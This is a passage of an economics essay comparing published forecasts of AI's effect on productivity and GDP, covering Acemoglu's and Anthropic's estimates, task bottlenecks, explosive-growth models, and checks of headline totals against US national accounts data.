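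Time spent outside the chat could matter more. Anthropic's method can't measure the time a user spends checking the result, correcting it or pasting it into a report. If that takes another 18 minutes on a 90-minute task, the total time with AI rises to 36 minutes and the saving falls from 80% to 60%. Randomised trials have mostly found savings smaller than 80%, and some found none. Anthropic suggests this unmeasured work and the use of older models as possible reasons.

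### Counting an 80% saving as 0.8 or 1.6

Anthropic entered its 80% time saving into the formula as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the old time and the new one, rather than as 0.8. A task that takes a fifth of its former time has a ratio of 5, and ln(5) is about 1.6, so the saving counts twice as much. The table shows that the gap between the two methods is small for small savings and grows as savings increase. The last column gives the same change as extra output per hour, which some studies report instead.

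| Time saved | Linear | Logarithm | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 27% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 37% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 400% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 1,900% |

The right formula depends on what people do when a kind of work becomes cheaper. Suppose an economy spends 10% of its GDP on writing reports, all of it on pay, and AI cuts the time by 80%. In the linear case, readers want no more reports than before, and the saving frees workers whose pay equals 8% of GDP to do other work. If the economy keeps spending 10% of its GDP on reports, it gets five times as many. The logarithmic formula then gives a rise in output of about 17%, though the extra reports add to output only if somebody values them.

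The logarithm is a standard choice in growth models, and it may suit software, where most firms have a backlog of things they want to build. The linear figure seems closer to the truth for invoices or compliance forms, since hardly anyone wants five times as many. The choice makes little difference when savings are around 27%, as in Acemoglu's calculation, but at 80% the logarithm doubles the forecast.

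### Why the two estimates differ sixteenfold

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.066 points of TFP a year. Anthropic's estimate is 1.08 points a year, about 16 times as much. (Anthropic gives a labour share of 0.64, but 1.08 is 60% of 1.8, so this comparison uses 60%.) The gap can be split into four parts.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
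| Time or labour cost saved | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| How an 80% saving counts | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Labour share | 53% | 60% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain a year, in points | 0.066 | 1.08 | 16 |

The 11% is worked out backwards from Anthropic's result. A gain of 1.8 points a year for ten years totals 18 points, and dividing that by 1.6 gives about 11% of the wage bill. This is approximate because savings vary from task to task. Even so, Anthropic's calculation covers less work than the 19.9% of GDP that Acemoglu considers exposed. Anthropic's figure in the first row is higher only because Acemoglu then removes 77% of the exposed work as unprofitable, while Anthropic assumes that employers adopt everything.

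The size of the saving and the use of logarithms together account for a factor of six between the two estimates. If Anthropic had counted its 80% saving as 0.8 instead of using logarithms, its TFP gain would have been about 0.54 points a year. Replacing the 80% with Acemoglu's 27% would have lowered it further, to about 0.18. The remaining gap comes almost entirely from the profitability test. Anthropic's assumption on that may be the better one for chatbots, though universal adoption within ten years is at the fast end of the range for earlier technologies.

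### Correcting for failed tasks

Anthropic's first estimate assumed that every conversation succeeded. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption in January. It used a million conversations from Claude's consumer service and a million records from the API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. In the consumer service, success rates were about 70% for the simplest tasks and 66% for college-level ones. In the API records, they fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more.

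Multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate lowered the estimated productivity gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the consumer service and 1.0 for the API. Also correcting for slow tasks that delay the rest of a job lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The success-rate correction implies that a failed attempt takes no time. Appel and colleagues defend this assumption for jobs with several parts, where workers use AI only for the parts it does well. But workers often discover a failure only after trying. Suppose AI does a ten-hour job in two hours and succeeds two times in three, and the worker does the job by hand after a failure. The average job then takes 2 + 10 ÷ 3 = 5.3 hours, and the logarithmic gain is 0.63. The success-rate correction instead gives 1.07, which is the gain from a successful attempt, 1.61, multiplied by the success rate. If all the work went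 this way, the 1.8 points would shrink to about 0.7, before counting the time it takes to notice the failure.

The repeated 1.8 is also weaker confirmation than it looks. With ten times as many conversations, far more rare tasks turned up, and the researchers had to decide which ones to count. They required a task to appear at least 200 times in the million consumer conversations, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier 1.8. When they counted every task with at least 15 appearances, the result was about 5 points a year. The API records also gave 1.8 with the 200-appearance cut-off, which is somewhat better evidence. Still, the coverage factor can nearly triple the answer, and we can't tell from the data how common a use must be before it stands for a whole occupation's work.

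### Other forecasts on the same formula

Several other groups have used the same formula with their own numbers. In the table, the share in use combines whatever each group assumed about profitability and adoption.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Share in use | Saving | Labour share | Points a year, TFP | Points a year, labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.1 |
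| Arnon | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25%, rising to 40% | Applied | 0.15 on average to 2035 | – |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 0.68 | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025), US | 10% to 80%, by sector | 30% to 60% by 2034 | 30% | Not applied | – | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 25% | Wide adoption | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | about 11% | 100% | 80%, counted as 1.6 | 60% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
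| Appel and colleagues | as Anthropic | 100% | as Anthropic, × success rate | – | – | 1.0 to 1.2 |

Arnon's forecast adds a timetable to Acemoglu's formula. He assumes that businesses adopt AI much as they did the commercial web and cloud computing. AI's contribution to TFP growth therefore rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades. AI raises TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and by 3.7% by 2075. The share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, partly because the most exposed industries are growing fastest. Their faster growth also leaves a lasting increase in annual growth of a little under 0.04 points.

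Aghion and Bunel get ten times Acemoglu's result by raising three of his four factors. Their 60% exposed share comes from a study that rated abilities instead of tasks. It is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of GDP. They assume that 50% of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, based on Svanberg and colleagues' projection for vision tasks if computing costs fall by 22% a year. Their 40% saving is an average that includes the programming trial Acemoglu left out.

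Their method also treats a gain in output per hour as an equal cut in cost, which overstates the saving, as with the support agents in the previous section. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every factor, Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which puts Acemoglu's result at the bottom. In their rough comparison with history, AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the digital boom in the United States, and 1.3 if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

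Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have published three versions of their estimate. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to seven countries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) calculated gains for 65 American industries and raised the top of the TFP range to 0.9 points.

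The 2025 version multiplies a 30% productivity gain by each sector's exposure and by an adoption rate. Its slow, medium and fast adoption paths are modelled on electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones, respectively. In knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed, depending on what software firms build on top of the models. Productivity in such a sector rises by 4.5% over ten years with 50% exposure and 30% adoption, and by 14.4% with 80% exposure and 60% adoption. These sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy, so on their own they would raise productivity across the economy by between 1.1% and 3.6%.

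Filippucci and colleagues don't multiply by the labour share. They reason that someone who finishes a task in less time also frees the desk and the computer, so the whole cost of the task falls, not just the pay. This seems right for an office that can take on more work in the same space, but less convincing for a hospital, where a doctor who writes notes faster doesn't free an operating theatre. Leaving out the labour share makes the result about three quarters larger than multiplying by 57%, as Acemoglu does.

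In a much-quoted March 2023 forecast, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7% (*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, 2023). A later Goldman Sachs article, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, estimated that AI could automate about 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies and add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a ten-year period of wide adoption. If the whole ten-year gain came from the automated tasks, automation would have to save about 60% of their cost.

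They then added only 0.4 points to their forecast of American GDP growth by 2034. One reason was to avoid double counting. Their forecasts already include technological progress, and computing has been the main source of productivity growth for two or three decades, so they had already assumed part of AI's contribution. The other reason is that underlying productivity growth has been slowing. The double-counting problem applies to every forecast in the table. A reader who adds 1.8 points to the recent trend assumes that AI's contribution comes on top of everything computers and software would otherwise have contributed.

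The measured effect so far is smaller than all of these forecasts except Acemoglu's and Arnon's. In September, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put AI's current net contribution to American GDP growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

### Better models and faster research

Critics of Acemoglu mostly accept his multiplication and object to what he leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that his paper covers AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses the most important channels in a single sentence, mainly that AI could speed up research and that the models will improve. Acemoglu set research aside because he didn't expect AI to transform science within the ten years his estimate covers. He also counted only the savings that existing studies had measured, which came from the models of 2022 and 2023.

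Of the two omissions, better models are easier to add to Acemoglu's formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to project how much more productive workers become as models grow. It projected a boost averaging 175% over the decade and multiplied that by Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57%. The result is about 20% over ten years, about 28 times his figure.

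Much of that increase has little to do with better models. The calculation leaves out the 23% profitability factor, which makes the result more than four times larger. It also treats the productivity boost as a cost saving, but a worker who produces 175% more per hour does each task in 64% less time, and no saving can exceed 100%. With a 64% saving and the profitability factor restored, Acemoglu's formula gives 1.7%. Better models alone therefore multiply his total by about 2.4, if the range of work they can do stays the same.

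The share of tasks worth automating won't stay the same, because better models can do more tasks and make more of them worth the cost. With Arnon's 40% exposed share, Aghion and Bunel's 50% profitable share, the 64% saving and a labour share of 57%, the total gain is 7.3%, or about 0.7 points a year. None of those values is extreme, but together they give ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The evidence since 2024, such as the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores, supports the critics on this point.

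Research is harder to fit in, because the formula adds up one-off savings, while better research could raise growth year after year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it, so the formula suits inventions of that kind. The dynamo, or electric generator, led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope changed how scientists make discoveries. Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on the process of innovation as a crucial open question.

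A small change in research could add more to growth than all the effects in Acemoglu's table. American TFP has mostly grown by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s. If new ideas produce growth of 0.8% a year and AI raises the flow of useful ideas by a quarter, annual growth rises by 0.2 percentage points. That is three times his estimate for all the tasks that AI makes cheaper, and it continues for as long as the flow of ideas stays higher. This assumes that growth rises in proportion to the flow of useful ideas, which is optimistic if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

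Acemoglu leaves out the automation of research, which his ten-year limit partly justifies because discoveries take time to reach the economy. Aghion and Bunel, who are far more optimistic, mention an AI system that proposed millions of possible new materials, but researchers still have to make and test each promising one in a laboratory. Their own figures also leave out the automation of research, although they say so prominently and treat the result as a possible lower bound. They also see a risk that growth could fall short of their figures, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out newer firms with better ideas.

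## How bottlenecks, falling prices and new work change the total

Most published totals treat tasks as independent and value every hour at today's wage. But tasks depend on each other, and the price of work falls when a machine can do it cheaply. Accounting for both effects halves some estimates and raises others. Whether an estimate rises or falls depends mainly on what the freed workers do next and how soon machines take over the slowest tasks.

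### When half of a job becomes free

Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who prepares reports with AI but still has to travel to every house. Suppose an inspector spends two hours on each visit and two hours writing the report, and so completes ten inspections in a 40-hour week. If AI writes the reports instantly and for free, the inspector has time for 20. Output doubles, but a better AI can't raise it any further, because every inspection still needs a two-hour visit.

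Most of the gain comes early. If AI cuts the writing time by 80%, an inspection takes 2.4 hours instead of four, and the inspector completes 67% more of them. A second cut of 80% brings the time down to 2.08 hours and adds only another 15%. Even with no writing time at all, the other two hours of work would remain, so output could at most double. The logarithmic formula behind Anthropic's forecast of 1.8 points a year has no such limit, and gives a gain of 124% from the first cut alone.

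Economists measure how much tasks need each other with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For a job with two equally important tasks, the standard formula is

output = (½ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where A and B are the amounts of each task. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

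With 10 units of each task, output is 10. If A becomes unlimited, its term in the formula shrinks to zero and output rises to 20, where it stays until somebody does more of B. A σ of 0 means that the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like visits and reports. A σ of 1 gives the logarithmic formula.

The table shows how output changes when A becomes free and unlimited. In the middle column, the worker does the same amount of B as before and takes the rest of the week off. In the last column, the worker spends the freed half of the week on B.

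| Elasticity | Freed time unused | Freed time spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The inspector is in the first row. A consultant might be in the second or third row, since unlimited analysis makes each client meeting more useful but can't replace all of them.

### Slow work takes a growing share

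After the first cut in writing time, visits take up 83% of the inspector's week instead of half. Whole economies shift in the same way. In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slow-improving ones grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease because the slow industries have to match the wages other employers pay, which raises their prices.

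Computers fit this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. Over the past half-century, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 50 million times. Computing became cheaper faster than people found new uses for it, as we would expect if the elasticity were below 1.

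Today's pay for a task is a good weight for the first savings on it but a poor one for later savings, because the task takes a smaller share of spending each time it gets cheaper.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. One review of those studies found an average of 0.3, and recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because firms can also change which tasks they automate, which makes replacement look easier.

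### Free software and free office work

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some part of the economy's work without limit. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP, then

GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if it is 0.3. For office work, Jones and Tonetti note that labour receives about two thirds of GDP and assume that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. Making this third of GDP free would raise the total by 19% at a σ of 0.3, or by 50% at 0.5. (Taylor (2026), in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, summarises an essay by Jones that also arrives at 19%, but for half of all economic inputs. At a σ of 0.3, half of all inputs would give 35%.)

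The 19% is low partly because the formula holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing afterwards, as in the middle column of the table above. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it as productively as the people and machines already there, GDP would rise by 78%.

If AI did all the work in Cognizant's $4.5 trillion at no cost and σ is 0.3, GDP would rise by about $2.2 trillion if the displaced workers stayed idle and by about $7.8 trillion if they all moved to equally productive work. Whether the headline is too high or too low therefore depends on what those workers do next as well as on bottlenecks. Accountants can't all become electricians, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the first decade.

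### Anthropic's recalculation

In their January report, Appel and colleagues (Anthropic, 2026) allowed for bottlenecks by combining the tasks within each occupation using an elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one task can replace another. At a σ of 0.5, the forecast of 1.8 percentage points a year fell to between 0.7 and 0.9, before any allowance for failed tasks. At a σ of 1.5, where workers gain by specialising in the tasks AI speeds up most, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

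The 0.5 case is less pessimistic than it sounds. At that value, the standard formula for combining speedups divides the hours a job used to take by the hours it takes now, so the calculation in effect adds up the time saved. This is why the result is so close to the 0.9 points that come from counting an 80% saving as 0.8 instead of using logarithms. The same method would give a smaller gain with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. For example, an 80% saving on half of a job would raise output by 33%, compared with 67% at 0.5.

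The correction also applies only within each occupation. Between occupations, the researchers used Hulten's theorem as before, so if AI speeds up a hospital's billing clerks but not its surgeons, the clerks' gain still counts in full.

### O-ring jobs

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Michael Kremer's model of production, in which one bad part can ruin the whole, to jobs. Kremer's model is named after the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the paper's model, a worker's output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time to do the others well.

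Suppose a job has four tasks, each gets ten hours a week, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time spent on it. The quality of the finished work is the product of the four. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. The finished work is then 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 2.4, times as good.

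Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. Once machines take over three of the tasks, the worker can spend all 40 hours on the fourth and do it four times as well as before. A machine that was good enough for the first three tasks would lower the quality of the fourth if it took that over too, though the firm would save a salary. Few tasks improve this steadily with more time, so real gains would be smaller.

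Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that pay can rise under partial automation. But partial automation can also reduce the number of workers needed. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents may spend longer on strategy, and a better and cheaper service may attract more clients. If it doesn't, fewer lawyers can do all the remaining work. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones contrasts radiologists, who do much more than read scans, with Uber drivers, whose whole job AI may be able to do.

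The value of automating a task also depends on the tasks before and after it. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can do in a row. A firm may give AI a step that a person does better, because AI already does the steps on either side and handing the work to a person and back would cost more. A modest improvement in AI can also produce a large jump in productivity if it joins two chains of automated steps. The basic sum scores each step separately, so it leaves out these effects.

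### Who gains when the price falls

Labour value measures work at today's wages, but nobody will pay a clerk's wage for work that software does for a few dollars. Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges $1,000 for a set of annual accounts, and AI starts doing $400 worth of the labour for $20. The labour value is $400, whoever benefits.

If rival firms can buy the same AI, competition pushes the price of the accounts towards $620, and the customers gain $380. If no rival has it, the firm's owners keep the $380 until one gets it. If only one company sells suitable AI, it can charge the firm nearly $400 and keep most of the gain. The people who do the rest of the work may also benefit if lower prices bring in more customers and few others have their skills. Jones makes this point in his slides, saying that the scarce links in a chain earn high returns.

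So far, AI prices suggest that buyers will get much of the gain. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis studied the prices that businesses pay for language models. According to their abstract, which Taylor (2026) reproduces in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*, the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, and the leading models change often. They also found that no single model is best at everything, which gives suppliers some power to charge more.

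AI companies may not lose revenue when prices fall, because customers may use much more AI, as the rising Claude Code bills showed. Still, the labour value is a poor estimate of what these companies could earn. In the toy economy, AI suppliers received about $0.19 million, less than 4% of the exposed labour value. Applying the same discounts to Cognizant's $4.5 trillion implies revenue of about $0.23 trillion, out of which the suppliers would have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Even if they charged the full value of the time saved, they would collect about $0.9 trillion, a fifth of Cognizant's figure.

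### Gains that the sum leaves out

Lower prices also lead people to buy things they couldn't afford before. If the price of accounts falls from $1,000 to $620 and the number of customers grows from 100 to 150, the original customers save $38,000. The 50 new customers valued the accounts at between $620 and $1,000, so they gain about $190 each, or $9,500 in all. That adds a quarter to the customers' gain, which the basic sum leaves out because nobody was doing this extra work before.

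The sum also misses tasks that don't exist yet. Gans cites Acemoglu and Restrepo, who distinguish the tasks that machines take over from new ones in which people have an advantage. Jones and Tonetti are more cautious, because if every task is essential, a new one can hold up all the others. Their model therefore treats inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But firms don't have to add a task that makes them worse off, so new work that customers choose to pay for should usually raise the total.

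Some gains barely appear in GDP. Taylor suggests that AI-based research could help people stay healthy for decades longer, and that this could matter more for well-being than faster growth. GDP can also easily miss improvements in the quality of ordinary services, such as a doctor having more time to listen.

Machines also keep improving after they take over a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. If the machine's cost then falls by 3% a year relative to the worker's, the machine costs 26% less than the worker after ten years and 46% less after twenty. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would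 have been lost.

This is a good reason to treat an estimate of today's savings as incomplete, but the numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage across private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

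### The case for very fast growth

Growth could be much faster if machines did nearly everything. A country can't quickly add workers, but it can build machines, and machines that need no workers can produce more machines. In such an economy,

growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Jones and Tonetti start with an economy that invests 20% of its output, has machines worth 2.5 times a year's output, and sees 5% of the machines wear out each year. These values give growth of 3% a year. If the machines became four times as productive, growth would be 27% a year.

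*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, builds on this feedback. Investment in computing automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment, while research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. The model also includes some factors that slow this process, such as the cost of expanding production capacity quickly. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI predicted annual growth of 30% and full automation within decades.

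According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model was $25 trillion. That is 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of this. That may justify a lot of investment, but the $50 trillion is based on today's wages. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes the model's findings as early results that need more investigation.

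Korinek and Suh's 2024 model also produces very fast growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, reports that if AI automates all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85% because people compete with machines that can do everything they do. The basic sum stops making sense in a scenario like this. It would value the labour at the whole American wage bill, $10.8 trillion, when output would soon be several times larger and the same work would sell for a fraction of its old price.

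Other models give different results for wages and the speed of growth. *Data-Driven Automation*, by Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), predicts explosive growth, with long-run wages that stagnate rather than collapse. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Growth was faster in the world with full replacement, by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and by 2.6 in the median simulation. RAND presents these figures as an upper bound because they assume that the advanced AI is safe and works as intended.

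### The reply from weak links

Defenders of slower forecasts point out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Taylor notes that computing power became about 100 million times cheaper without changing that rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

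If tasks worth 5% of GDP could never be automated, unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 at a σ of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their candidates for such tasks include comforting an elderly patient with dementia through the night and running a kindergarten class.

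A commenter on the LessWrong post *On not feeling the AGI* argues that GATE can't capture Baumol effects because all its tasks produce what is effectively a single consumer good. The model therefore can't represent an economy where people have all the software they want but not enough childcare. This seems a serious weakness in a forecast of 30% growth, though it matters less as AI gets closer to doing every task.

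Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which AI also speeds up research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth by 2040 approaches 10% a year in their March 2026 draft and reaches 13% in Jones's May slides. In that second future, income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

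Which future their model produces depends on a measure of feedback, Φ. When Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. With people improving at 0.5% a year and the economy starting from 3% growth, it is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The historical rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of about 1, and the 4% rate for computers gives about 2. If the historical rate were really 2%, Φ would be 1.1, and at half of 1.7% it would be 0.6. The slow future therefore sits close to the threshold, and the deciding number comes from the ChatGPT estimates of past automation.

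Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, but he expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the money would be. He also argues that AI able to work like an extra employee would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

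*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because the author thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

Physical work is probably the hardest part to forecast. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output can't grow without limit unless those tasks also grow or become ever more valuable. People keep such jobs if machines can't do them at any price, or if doing them takes more computing power than the economy can spare. Coey's incentive argument applies here too, because rising pay for electricians and carers makes a robot that can replace them more profitable. But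 a large potential profit doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a robot race in 2005.

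## Checking the totals against GDP and productivity data

If AI took over trillions of dollars' worth of work, the change would show up in national statistics on output, income and hours, so readers can check the published totals against those statistics. The comparison is rough because the statistics measure actual economic activity, while most of the totals are estimates of what AI could do. But it makes some claims about timing look very unlikely.

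### Comparing the totals with GDP and pay

American GDP was running at about $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports growth at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, which brings GDP to about $33 trillion. As a cross-check, the Fiscal Times' *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (2026) puts the national debt at $32.2 trillion, or 100.03% of GDP for the fiscal year that ended in September, so GDP over those twelve months was also about $32.2 trillion.

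Wages and salaries came to $13.6 trillion a year in the third quarter, according to FRED's *Compensation of Employees* (2026). Total compensation, which adds benefits such as health insurance, was $16.3 trillion a year in the second quarter, according to ALFRED's *National Income* (2026). The table shows four of the American estimates as a share of each official total.

| Official total | Size | Chopra and colleagues, $1.2 trillion | Yee and colleagues, $2.9 trillion | Cognizant, $4.5 trillion | Yee and colleagues without adoption, $6.4 trillion |
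|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $33.0 trillion | 4% | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| Total compensation | $16.3 trillion | 7% | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| Wages and salaries | $13.6 trillion | 9% | 21% | 33% | 47% |
| Wage bill from the employer survey, May 2025 | $10.8 trillion | 11% | 27% | 42% | 59% |

Cognizant's figure is 14% to 42% of the total it is compared with, depending on the row. The bottom row is the fairest measure of how much work the estimators think AI can do, because they took their pay data from that survey or similar ones. The GDP row gives a sense of scale. The compensation row slightly understates the share, because compensation includes benefits and the estimates don't.

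The survey's $10.8 trillion is only about a third of GDP, which understates wages' share of the economy. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025) puts wages and salaries at 42.7% of gross domestic income (GDP counted from the income side) in 2024. For 2025, FRED's *Gross domestic income* (2026) gives wages of $13.0 trillion, $2.2 trillion more than the survey, which misses overtime, many bonuses and some groups of workers. Applying Cognizant's 42% to all the wages in the national accounts would raise its headline estimate by nearly $1 trillion.

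The official totals also set a ceiling on estimates of first-round savings in the United States. If AI did every employee's work for free and the economy produced exactly what it produces now, employers would save $13.6 trillion in wages, or 41% of GDP, and about half of GDP with benefits included. All the published estimates are well below that ceiling, so an exposure score could be three times too high and still pass this test.

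The ceiling doesn't apply to later rounds, in which freed workers produce something else. The $7.8 trillion gain from Jones and Tonetti's formula is larger than the pay involved, and that is no reason to reject it, although there are other good reasons to doubt it.

### How Cognizant can publish both $4.5 trillion and $1 trillion

In a January 2026 essay for the World Economic Forum, *Talk of an AI bubble is overblown*, Cognizant's chief executive and two colleagues (Kumar, O'Donoghue and Crymes) write that AI could add $1 trillion to American GDP, "influence" $4.4 trillion of consumer purchases and perform work worth $4.5 trillion. The GDP figure comes from a model that Cognizant built with Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm.

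The three figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other and it makes no sense to add them together. The $4.5 trillion is existing pay, the $1 trillion is extra output, and the $4.4 trillion is spending in which AI plays some part, such as a washing machine bought after asking a chatbot which one to get. Most of those shoppers would presumably have bought a washing machine anyway.

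The $1 trillion is 22% of the $4.5 trillion. If employers used AI for half of the exposed work and it saved 45% of the time, they would free up labour worth about $1 trillion, before paying for the AI. The 45% is optimistic, since the evidence suggests time savings of about 30%. The $1 trillion therefore looks like a plausible, if generous, estimate of what might remain of the $4.5 trillion after the usual discounts. Cognizant doesn't present it that way, and the two figures came from separate exercises about two years apart.

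Cognizant announced the $1 trillion in 2024 as a gain over ten years. If GDP is $1 trillion higher by the tenth year, the gain is about 3% of today's GDP, or 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The 3% is roughly two to three times Acemoglu's estimate of 1.1% to 1.6%, but 0.3 points a year is far below Goldman Sachs' 1.5. If the $1 trillion is instead the sum of ten years' gains, it averages $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, which would put Cognizant among the lower estimates.

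Kumar and colleagues concede that "theory is not reality" and that capturing the value would take extraordinary effort. But they conclude from the three figures that "the returns on AI investment are within reach". That doesn't follow from the labour value, because investors' returns come only from what customers pay for AI, minus the cost of supplying it.

### What the estimates imply for productivity growth

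Suppose an office needs 100 hours to process 100 invoices and AI frees 27 of those hours. It can process the same 100 invoices in 73 hours or, if customers want more, 137 invoices in 100 hours. Output per hour rises by 37% either way. In general,

rise in labour productivity = 1 ÷ (1 − share of hours freed) − 1

At their midpoint, Yee and colleagues expect 27% of today's work hours to be automated by 2030, which implies a 37% rise in productivity. They used 2024 wages, so the rise is spread over the six years to 2030, or 5.4% a year. Anthropic puts average American productivity growth since 1947 at 2.1% a year. It was also 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

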